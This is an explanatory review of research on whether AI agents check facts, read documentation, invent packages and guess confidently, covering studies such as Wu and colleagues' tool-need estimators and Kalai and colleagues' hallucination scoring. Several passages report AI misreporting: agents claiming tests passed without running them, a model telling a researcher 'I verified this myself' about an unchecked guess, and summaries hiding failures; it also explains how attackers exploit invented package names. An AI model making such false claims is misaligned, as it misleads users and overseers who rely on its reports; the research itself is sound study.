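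Most of this documentation is for the agents. Instruction files, which tell agents how to work on a project, made up 35.4% of the 3,033 interactions, and notes that agents wrote for their own use made up another 25.1%. API references, which list a library's functions and their arguments, made up 1.3%, or 40 interactions.

Agents also rarely turned to documentation when something failed. Across 2,034 failed tests, failed builds and tool errors, they read documentation first in 109 cases, or 5.4%. They read code first in 31% of cases, repeated the failed action in 20% and went straight to an edit in 15%. They asked the user nine times. Gao and Chen also found no case of an agent explicitly checking code against documentation. Agents were less likely than usual to run a test soon after reading a document, even after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the work.

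These percentages support only limited conclusions. The study covers only files in the project's repository. It excludes documentation on the web and comments inside source files, and an agent that ran `curl -h all` would not count as having read anything. References for outside libraries are usually on the web, so the 1.3% may mostly reflect where people keep them. Reading the code after a failure may also be a better check than reading documentation, since the code determines what the program does. Reading documentation had the highest recovery rate, but the researchers could observe the outcome in only 11 of those 109 episodes. Seven of those 11 ended well, and Gao and Chen decline to draw any conclusion from that.

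For a controlled test in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 coding tasks from 115 real repositories and listed the files an agent needed to inspect for each. In one type of task, they moved a file from another project into a package, where its links to other files no longer worked, and asked the agent to remove the file that did not belong. An agent could find the stray file by tracing those links, but some skipped this step and deleted the wrong file.

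The share of runs with a reading failure ranged from 18.5% to 98.5%, depending on the task and the agent:

| Task | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a function | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Moving, adding or deleting files | 18.5% | 67.5% |
| Running or testing a function | 51.0% | 98.5% |

These figures combine two opposite faults. A run failed if the agent skipped any file on the list or unnecessarily inspected files beyond it, so an agent that read one file too many counts the same as one that read nothing. Do and colleagues read the logs and report that agents tended to act before they understood the repository, but they don't give separate rates for the two faults. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

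The software around the model also made a large difference. When running or testing functions, GPT-5 failed in 51% of cases with one agent framework and 97.5% with another. Do and colleagues tried to reduce failures in two frameworks running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding written rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect relevant files first, lowered reading failures from 52% to 39% in one framework and from 60% to 56% in the other, but made both agents fail more tasks. Rules and special-purpose tools chosen to suit each task lowered reading failures to 21% and 44%, and both agents completed more tasks than before. Since the model read more when it had a convenient tool for tracing dependencies, it could presumably tell all along that reading was useful.

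### Packages that do not exist

Programs often import packages, which are pieces of code that others have published on a central index. A model writing a program from memory may name a package that does not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. The samples named packages about 2.2 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for models with downloadable weights.

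These models are old and had no tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current agent that installs what it imports and sees an error when a package is missing. The study's finding about repetition is more useful. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore predict a name that models often invent and publish a harmful package under it. An agent that checks only whether the package exists will then be falsely reassured, just as the name of curl's Kerberos option remained after the feature was removed. The agent also has to check who published the package and what it contains.

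The newer test by Dasu and colleagues also covers invented packages, but its rates are not comparable with those from Spracklen and colleagues. Every request in the newer test was impossible to satisfy, while Spracklen and colleagues counted invented names among all the packages that models mentioned during mostly ordinary tasks.

### Agents that skip the tests

An agent may also report a check that it never made. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents small repositories, recorded the commands they ran and compared these with the agents' final messages. He tested 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with 18 runs each. One of his measures counts runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed when it had run none, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost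 nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two. Most of the other combinations never did.

Because the measure pools three behaviours, the rate of invented test results alone could be lower than the reported number for either product, or even zero. With only 18 runs, two failures are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 35%, and five with about 10% to 54%. The test therefore does not establish that Gemini CLI is worse than Claude Code, but it suggests that such reports are uncommon on short tasks in recent agents.

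In another part of the same test, which bears more directly on checking, a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Parikh counted how often the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction, using six replies from each combination of model and agent program. Claude Code never went along silently, and neither did Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 in OpenCode, an agent program that works with many models. OpenAI's Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode went along silently all six times. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so only three times in Google's own program, so the surrounding software matters here as well. The count does not distinguish agents that never opened the documentation from agents that read it and said nothing, and only the first group failed to check.

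### Tests by model developers

Some developers now test for unchecked claims before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test similar to the question about `--follow`. A user asks for the exact command for a program missing from the model's training data. In one version, the model has no tools and should admit that it doesn't know. In the other, the user quotes a slightly wrong example from a teammate, and the model should use its tools to test the example before confirming it. Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly on both, a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7.

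Another test uses small codebases written to mislead. For example, a function may silently cap a value that another part of the program passes to it. Anthropic asked the model for the final value, which it could find only by tracing the code through several files. Opus 4.7 answered wrongly 25% of the time, apparently because it guessed from variable names, while Opus 4.8 made no mistakes.

The results look less impressive when compared with ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers flagged problems by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions with Opus 4.8, and the card prints five examples. Two are labeled "Cheap verification skipped", which Anthropic defines as stating an easy-to-check guess as fact. In one of these, a user wanted the Claude app to show which language its dictation feature was set to. The model left the indicator off one screen, saying that screen had no language setting. When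 the user asked why, the model checked and found that dictation there did use a language.

A third example, labelled as a fabrication, is worse. A researcher doubted a label showing which model had produced a set of transcripts and asked Claude to investigate. Claude gave the question to a second copy of itself, which could not find the answer and offered a guess. Claude then told the researcher, "I verified this myself", and gave the guess as the answer. It had verified some side details but not the model's identity, and the guess was wrong. The researcher eventually got the right answer from a colleague.

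The five printed examples from 5,600 sessions can't be used to estimate a rate, because Anthropic chose them as illustrations and a reviewer can easily overlook a plausible guess. But they help explain how a model can do very well on the tests and still skip checks in actual work. Anthropic describes the tests as short and simple, and warns that they predict less about long sessions, where these failures are most likely. The tests with misleading codebases and the unfamiliar program also made the doubtful fact central to the question, whereas in the dictation case it was a passing assumption in a much larger job, and the user had not asked about it.

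The next model also improved on a test of honesty but still presented guesses as facts. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two configurations of this model (Anthropic, 2026). On a test of whether a model's summary of its coding work hides failures, Digital Applied (2026) reports a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On the version of this test in Opus 4.8's own card, Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in 3.7% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview in 27.6%. The improvement over a few generations is large, but *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings from 886 internal sessions, lists six recurring kinds of failure in Mythos 5, including skipping verification that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

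The summary test also measures whether a model reports what a check found, which is slightly different from whether it checks. The failures are already in the transcript when the model writes its summary, so a model that leaves them out has withheld the result of a check.

### Public facts

Chatbots also face the decision of whether to check when someone asks about a rule, a date or a deadline. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. According to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several also gave rules that apply in only one of the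 UK's four nations as if they applied across the UK.

A chatbot that gives an outdated answer may have answered from memory without checking, but it may also have searched and found last year's figure, or opened the right page and misreported it.

The mistake about the four nations is the same as the curl problem, but with countries instead of versions. Someone in Scotland who asks about voter identification needs the rule for a particular election in Scotland. A chatbot that searches for "UK voter ID rules" may find an accurate government page about England and repeat it with a citation. Its answer may look more trustworthy than one from memory, but it checked the rule for the wrong place.

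## Can a model tell which facts it needs to check?

A model can only partly tell which facts it needs to check. To decide, it needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right without checking. Language models carry information about this, but many use it badly when deciding whether to call a tool. Predicting whether the call will help is harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns.

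*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, tested two ways of measuring a model's self-knowledge. In the first, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the second, the researchers trained a model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question before proposing one. Both methods worked fairly well. The second estimate is close to the $p$ in the rule for when a check is worth making, and it rose when the context contained relevant source material, as it should after a successful check. However, it was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

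An assistant also has to know what its tools can do. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models know when to call a tool, when to ask a follow-up question and when to admit that the available tools can't answer the question. If a user wants a table booked but gives no time, the assistant should ask for one. If the user wants tomorrow's weather and the only tool is a calendar, the assistant should say it can't answer. According to *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the test also allows a direct answer, and it has 3,652 multiple-choice items and 300 that a language model grades. The best tool-calling models of early 2025 still had a lot of room for improvement. Training a model to prefer the right action over the wrong ones helped considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning.

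When2Call assigns each item one correct action for every model. That is reasonable when the user has left out the time of a booking, but not for deciding whether to look up a fact, because one model may answer correctly without looking it up and another may not. Sun and colleagues sorted their tasks into three difficulty levels, the same for every model, and confirmed the levels by running all the tasks without tools. Most models sometimes get the middle-level tasks right without tools. Wu and colleagues instead labelled each question separately for each model.

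### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues put each question to a model under three conditions: with no tool, with a tool it had to use, and with a tool it could choose whether to use. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the tool helped that model on that question, which gives a standard for judging its decision in the third.

A model has a true need for help if its score without the tool falls below a set standard. True utility records whether the tool raises the score, lowers it or leaves it alone. True affordability applies when calls are limited and should go, as in the example of the forty claims, to the questions with the largest gain

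$$\Delta(x)=s_{\text{tool}}(x)-s_{\text{none}}(x)$$

where $s_{\text{tool}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{none}}(x)$ are its scores on question $x$ with and without the tool. Need therefore corresponds to a low $p$ in the earlier rule, utility to $q-p$, and affordability brings in the cost $c$. Since no score can exceed 1, the gain can't exceed $1-s_{\text{none}}(x)$. A model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain from a search, but a model that answers badly may gain nothing either.

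The study covers seven models, two tools and six tasks. Six of the models have downloadable weights and range from 3 to 120 billion parameters. The seventh is GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026. Three tasks use web search:

- writing a paragraph about each of 500 subjects from real ChatGPT conversations (the entity task)
- answering 500 real user queries
- answering 314 short factual questions, such as where the singer Usher was born

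The other three, which use a calculator, are school word problems with their small numbers replaced by large ones, products of several numbers, and squares of a single large number.

### Searching for 500 subjects

The subjects of the entity task include National Guards, "Damodaran" and "CDA01", a device for measuring electric current. Only 262 of the 500 subjects have a Wikipedia page. To score a paragraph, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split it into separate claims and judge each one using web search. The score is the share of claims that GPT-4o judged correct.

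The random-choice column in the table below is calculated from the other figures. It gives the score a model could expect if it searched equally often but picked the subjects at random.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Own decision | Share searched | Random choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
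| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Two models were clearly better than chance at choosing which subjects to search for. GPT-OSS-120B would have gained 0.15 points by always searching, and it gained 0.11 with only 30% of the searches, which is useful if searches are expensive. Four others hardly chose at all, since Mistral's model never searched and three models searched for more than 90% of the subjects. GPT-5.5 did choose, but it gained no more than it would have by choosing at random. However, its average gain from search was only 0.01, so this task could hardly have shown a modest skill at choosing.

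Some of this behaviour comes from the surrounding software. In an earlier version of the study, which asked for the decision in a separate prompt, the same Mistral model searched for 172 of the 500 subjects.

Wu and colleagues give two costs for GPT-5.5's searches, $0.94 and $5.80, and do not explain the difference. The figures may come from two set-ups, or one may cover the search fees and the other the whole task. If both refer to the entity task, where the model searched for about 160 subjects, each search cost about 0.6 to 3.6 cents.

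For GPT-OSS-120B, the study reports how often search helped and how often it did harm. It groups scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 and above), and counts the model as truly needing search when its score without search is low or middle. The model needed help with 350 subjects, and search moved 44% of those answers, about 154, into a higher band. Of the 150 answers that were already good, search moved 32%, about 48, into a lower one. If GPT-OSS-120B had identified perfectly when it needed search, it could have skipped 150 searches and avoided those 48 losses, but more than half of its remaining searches would still have brought no improvement. When the model received the results in a fresh prompt instead of in the running conversation, search improved 51% of the answers that needed help and worsened 34% of the good ones.

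Search made the answer worse on the subject "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. With search, it found pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and Sky Blue FC, an American women's team. It wrote about those and scored 0.58. Search led it to the wrong subject, or at least a less likely one. But the scoring also favoured the first answer, which called the colour "light" and "calming", because such claims are very hard to get wrong. Among answers that had top marks, search lowered the completeness rating of only about 11% and the relevance rating of only about 9%.

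### What the scores can and cannot support

Choosing its searches better probably wouldn't gain GPT-5.5 the full 0.09 that the last column of the table suggests. The optimum is found by comparing both finished answers and keeping the better one, which no assistant can do before it searches, so Wu and colleagues call it an upper bound.

Luck also inflates the optimum. If search made no difference and every answer had an 85% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0, the better of two independent runs would average $1-0.15^2\approx 0.98$, so a useless tool would appear to offer a gain of 0.13. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the two runs tend to succeed and fail on the same subjects. But GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, and the scoring varies too, so the better of two runs without search would be a fairer comparison than a single run. The same variation exaggerates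 the harm from search, because a perfect score can only stay the same or fall.

The evidence that GPT-4o's verdicts are reliable is also thin. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 responses and accepted 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. The third reviewer agreed with the other two about which verdicts were wrong hardly more often than chance would predict. Wu and colleagues treat the review as a limited check, not as proof that the judge is reliable. The reviewers also saw each verdict before deciding whether to accept it, which probably made them more lenient.

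The scoring probably has two biases. First, it favours answers written with search. GPT-4o used web search to judge claims and was instructed to mark a claim false if it was uncertain. An accurate claim about an obscure subject may therefore fail because the web has little to confirm it, while a claim copied from a search result is easy to confirm. Second, a response with no claims scores 0, so an honest "I don't know" ranks below a paragraph that is invented except for one true sentence.

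### GPT-5.5 on the other tasks

| Task | Never use the tool | Always use it | Own decision | Share of questions with a call | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user queries | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 32% | 0.94 |
| Short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% | 0.76 |
| Word problems | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 29% | 0.76 |
| Products | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% | 1.00 |
| Squares of large numbers | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

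On real user queries, GPT-5.5 scored as well as it did when it always searched, with about a third as many searches. On the multiplication problems, it called the calculator 66% of the time but turned out to need it only about 1% of the time. The unnecessary calls did almost no harm because a calculation takes so little time.

Oddly, constant searching lowered the score on the short factual questions from 0.65 to 0.57. Errors in the answer key may be part of the reason. The key lists Warren Buffett as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, but Greg Abel replaced him at the start of 2026, before GPT-5.5 existed. It also gives the release date of OpenAI's o3 model as 31 January 2025, when the smaller o3-mini came out. A model that searched and found the right answer to either question would lose a point. Still, all six open models gained a lot from search on the same questions (GPT-OSS-120B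 went from 0.38 to 0.76), so the errors can't have completely invalidated the test.

### Asking a model whether it needs help

A tool call shows what a model decided but not why. To test separately whether a model would report needing help, Wu and colleagues asked it about each question without mentioning any tool. They tried three wordings: a form to fill in, "Do you know the answer?", and "Do you need help?" The wording noticeably changed the answers, so a developer who relies on such a question would have to test several versions of it.

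Most models were fairly consistent, calling the tool more often on questions where they had reported needing it, but there were large exceptions. Mistral's model tended to overstate its need for help but never searched on the entity task, while Llama tended to understate its need but searched every time. In the calculator tasks, GPT-5.5 rarely reported a need, and it made many of its calls on the products after reporting none.

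Consistency is not accuracy, either. An earlier version of the study compares reported and true need for GPT-5.5 on the entity task:

| | Reported a need | Reported no need |
|---|---|---|
| True need | 113 | 75 |
| No true need | 70 | 242 |

GPT-5.5 identified the subjects it needed help with better than chance, but much less accurately than the totals alone would suggest. It reported needing help with 183 subjects and actually needed help with 188. But it missed 75 of those 188 and flagged 70 subjects that it could already handle. Its reports were right for 71% of the subjects, while random reports at the same rate would have been right for about 53%.

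### Reading need from hidden states

For each token in a question, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes its next word from the final layer's hidden state for the last token. Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict true need from that hidden state, without changing the language model itself. They split the questions into five parts and always tested the network on a part it had not trained on.

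This estimator predicted need more accurately than the models' own reports in most cases, with the largest gains for small models. Wu and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that models encode whether they know an answer but often fail to express it. One of their comparisons supports the explanation. They trained a separate language model, T5-large, on the same labels but let it read only the text of the questions. On the entity task, decisions based on hidden states scored between 0.02 and 0.12 higher than T5-large's decisions for all six open models. The hidden states apparently contain something about the model's own knowledge that isn't obvious from the question. (A few hundred examples may be too few to train T5-large well, however.)

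The estimator also had an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because it learned from hundreds of labelled examples what the researchers counted as need. A model that is only asked "Do you need help?" has no information showing that a score of 0.85 means yes and 0.95 means no. Some of the gap would probably close if the models' reports included confidence levels adjusted to their past record, but Wu and colleagues did not try this.

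How well the estimator works depends heavily on the questions. One measure is how often it scores a question with true need higher than one without, which guessing would do 50% of the time. In the earlier version of the study, this figure ranged from 50% for Gemma to 88% for Qwen3-30B-IT on the short factual questions. On real user queries, which are closer to what an assistant faces, it was mostly between 54% and 67%.

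Better predictions of need did not reliably produce better answers. Compared with the models' own decisions, letting the estimator decide on each call raised the score in 12 of 30 combinations of an open model and a task, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in four. These counts exclude the squares, for which two models had too few useful examples to train on. Llama had the largest gain, from 0.00 to 0.13 on the products, because the estimator skipped some calls to a calculator that Llama could not use properly. On the entity task, Mistral's model rose from 0.70 to 0.79 because the estimator made it search at all. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the larger losses, from 1.00 to 0.91 on the products, because the estimator cut its calculator calls from 61% of problems to 4%. By the rule for checking, that cut makes sense only if a calculator call is more than about 16% as bad as a wrong answer, which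 is hard to imagine.

### Why the benefit of a search is harder to predict

Need depends on the model and the question. Utility also depends on what the tool returns and whether the model can use the result. For example, a model can't tell from the question about Sky Blue that the search engine will return football clubs.

Wu and colleagues trained two more estimators to predict utility directly. One used the model's hidden state after reading only the question, and the other used the hidden state after the model had also read a description of the tool. Adding the description helped little and sometimes made results worse. For Qwen3-30B-IT on the short factual questions, the estimator without the description triggered a search 94% of the time, and the model scored 0.74. With the description, the estimator triggered a search 5% of the time, and the score fell to 0.34. The description's content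 may partly explain this, since it says little more than that the tool searches the web for current information and doesn't indicate which searches will succeed.

An estimator that detects need but not benefit can lower a model's score, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B on real user queries. The model scored 0.53 without search and 0.45 when it always searched. When it decided for itself whether to search, it scored 0.57. The need estimator sent 68% of the queries to search, and the score fell to 0.50. The utility estimator that read only the question sent 99% to search, and the score fell to 0.46. The model's own judgment was the best option available on this task, although the study generally found such judgments unreliable.

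A calculator helps a model in almost exactly the cases where the model needs it. Qwen3-30B-A3B got 42% of the multiplication problems right unaided and all of them right with the calculator, so the tool helped on exactly the 58% that the model would otherwise have missed. To decide when to use a verification tool like this, an assistant has to estimate little more than whether it needs help. With an evidence tool such as web search, it would also have to predict what evidence the search would return.

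Even a perfect calculator doesn't help a model that can't use it properly. Llama called the calculator on all 1,000 squares and got every one wrong, as it had without the calculator. On the word problems, always using the calculator corrected 10 of Llama's answers and made 219 correct ones wrong. An assistant that considers only whether it knows the answer would keep making such calls, since it does need help.

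### Choosing with a limited number of calls

To test affordability, Wu and colleagues gave the models an imaginary budget of $10,000 for the whole task and varied the price of a search. At $25 a search, a model could search for 400 of the 500 subjects. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they regularly overspent even when the prompt stated how many searches remained. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often went over the limit at prices above $50. All the models overspent when they had to work out the remaining number themselves from the price and the calls so far.

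They also searched for the wrong subjects. When allowed only one search, some models picked one of the subjects that would gain most from it, but their choices matched the best ones less and less as they were allowed more searches. Most models did slightly worse when told the price of a search than when it wasn't mentioned, and Mistral and Llama did considerably worse.

The need estimator was more useful here than when calls were unlimited, because it can rank questions by the probability it gives each one. With a limit of 40% on the entity task, it raised Qwen3-30B-IT's score from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71. It beat the models' own decisions on five of the six open models and tied with them on GPT-OSS-120B.

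The comparison slightly favors the estimator, which had all 500 subjects before it allocated any searches. The models decided on one subject at a time and didn't get any searches they requested after reaching the limit. A model that requests searches for 95% of subjects will therefore use up its allowance on the first ones. An assistant that answers one user after another also can't rank questions it hasn't received yet. But it can rank the claims in a long answer it has already drafted, such as the installation guide with forty claims and five checks, and this kind of estimator would suit that task much better.

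### Confidence in the tool call itself

An assistant may correctly decide to use a tool and still write the wrong call. *MICE for CATs* (2025) uses a model's hidden states to estimate the chance that a call is correct. The method uses the logit lens, which turns the hidden state of an intermediate layer into words as if that layer were the last. Applying the lens at every layer gives a series of draft calls. Drafts from the early layers tend to be gibberish, and later ones gradually come to resemble the final call.

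The method then measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A simple classifier uses these similarities and the probability the model assigned to its output to predict whether the call is correct. The reasoning is that if the drafts still change drastically in the last few layers, the model may not have settled on a call, which the final probability alone would not show.

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), a later account of the method, describes its test data as synthetic English requests that call 50 different programs. It also replaces the usual calibration error with a measure called expected tool-calling utility. This change is sensible because an estimator with low calibration error isn't necessarily useful for deciding which calls to run.

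This kind of confidence doesn't show whether an assistant needs to check a fact. A high score for `curl -h all` would mean only that the command is probably the right one for the request. The score would be most useful for commands that change something, where a low score is a reason to ask the user first. Both this method and the need estimator require access to hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI do not offer to outside developers, so Wu and colleagues could build estimators for the six open models but not for GPT-5.5.

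## Why does training reward a confident guess?

Many models carry some information about which questions they can answer correctly, yet they guess at the others instead of looking up the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title without searching the web. The paper argues that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that most tests then reward guessing over admitting doubt. A revised version with new experiments appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

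### Errors from learning to predict text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues prove that the resulting model will make errors even if that text contains none. Their proof links producing true statements to the easier task of recognising them.

Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors picked at random. The language model can sort them if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Then

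$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test set it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the cutoff under the model and their total probability in the training text.

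The factor of 2 follows from looking at the two ways to mislabel a statement. A false statement above the cutoff makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test set, but the model produces it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. A true statement below the cutoff has too little probability. If $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must be on other statements below the cutoff, nearly all of which are false. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. Pretraining also tends to make $\delta$ small, since a model with a large $\delta$ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. So if a model would mislabel 10% of birthday statements, at least about 20% of the birthday statements it produces will be false.

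No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model can only know the birthdays it has seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound reflects birthdays the model never saw, not forgetting of those it saw once. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. The bound also includes a correction for the amount of data, about 12 percentage points for a million training facts and 1.5 for 100 million, so the simple version holds only for very large collections.

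Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. But rarity doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, probably because it reads the word as four chunks rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

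The proof covers only pretrained models. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless at predicting text. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where $p$ is 1/365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

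The remedy is to deduct $k$ points for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. A guess then earns $p-(1-p)k$ on average, and it beats the zero for "I don't know" when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is $k=t/(1-t)$, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75% and 9 gives 90%. Awarding $t$ points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, has the same effect.

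Researchers had used penalties for wrong answers before, usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring in the question. For example, a question might say "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then list the points for each outcome. Without that instruction, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. With it, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues also want the instruction added to benchmarks that developers already care about, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

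### Adding the option to check

These tests offer a choice between guessing and abstaining, but an assistant with tools can also look the answer up. Suppose a check costs $c$ points and raises the chance of a right answer from $p$ to $q$. It then earns $q-(1-q)k-c$, which beats a guess when

$$(q-p)(1+k)>c$$

This is the earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost, with $L=1+k$, since a false answer loses the point and incurs the penalty. If $p$ is 0.7, $q$ is 0.95 and $c$ is 0.3, the average scores are:

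| Penalty for an error | Guess | Check | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.70** | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0 |
| 3 | −0.20 | **0.50** | 0 |
| 15 | −3.80 | −0.10 | **0** |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing scores best. Checking scores best at penalties between 0.2 and 13, and abstaining scores best above that. A model without tools should guess until the penalty reaches about 2.3, so a threshold suited to closed-book questions is wrong for a model that can search. At a penalty of 3, a model that had learned only when to abstain would score half a point less per question than one that checks.

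Right-or-wrong grading therefore gives no reward for abstaining. It does reward a check that finds the right answer, but by less than the check is worth to someone whom a false answer would harm. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, searching improves accuracy enough to be worthwhile anyway. GPT-5 answered 49% correctly without search in Kalai and colleagues' test, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search. Even with no penalty for wrong answers, a search would be worthwhile there if the deduction for searching were below about 0.46 points per question. When a search finds nothing, though, right-or-wrong grading still favours making up an answer over abstaining.

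### Models that abstain more and less

Two small OpenAI models show how much accuracy scores can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
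| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

If only accuracy counts, o4-mini wins the first comparison, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it scored slightly higher than o4-mini, so its earlier low score had come from caution. That caution was well judged, because roughly nine in ten of the guesses it had held back were wrong. Guessing raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly by only 6.

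Kalai and colleagues then tested four larger models on the same questions. They also tried to reduce hallucinations by having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores. The net scores are for single answers with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right / wrong, single answer | Right / wrong, abstaining on disagreement | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
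|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Answering twice cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included the penalty, the method raised all four net scores. It also did better when the stated penalty was zero, but that result is less informative because the researchers had switched to a version that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

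Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour without any new training, as the last two columns show, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero with single answers, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark designed to penalise errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The score runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

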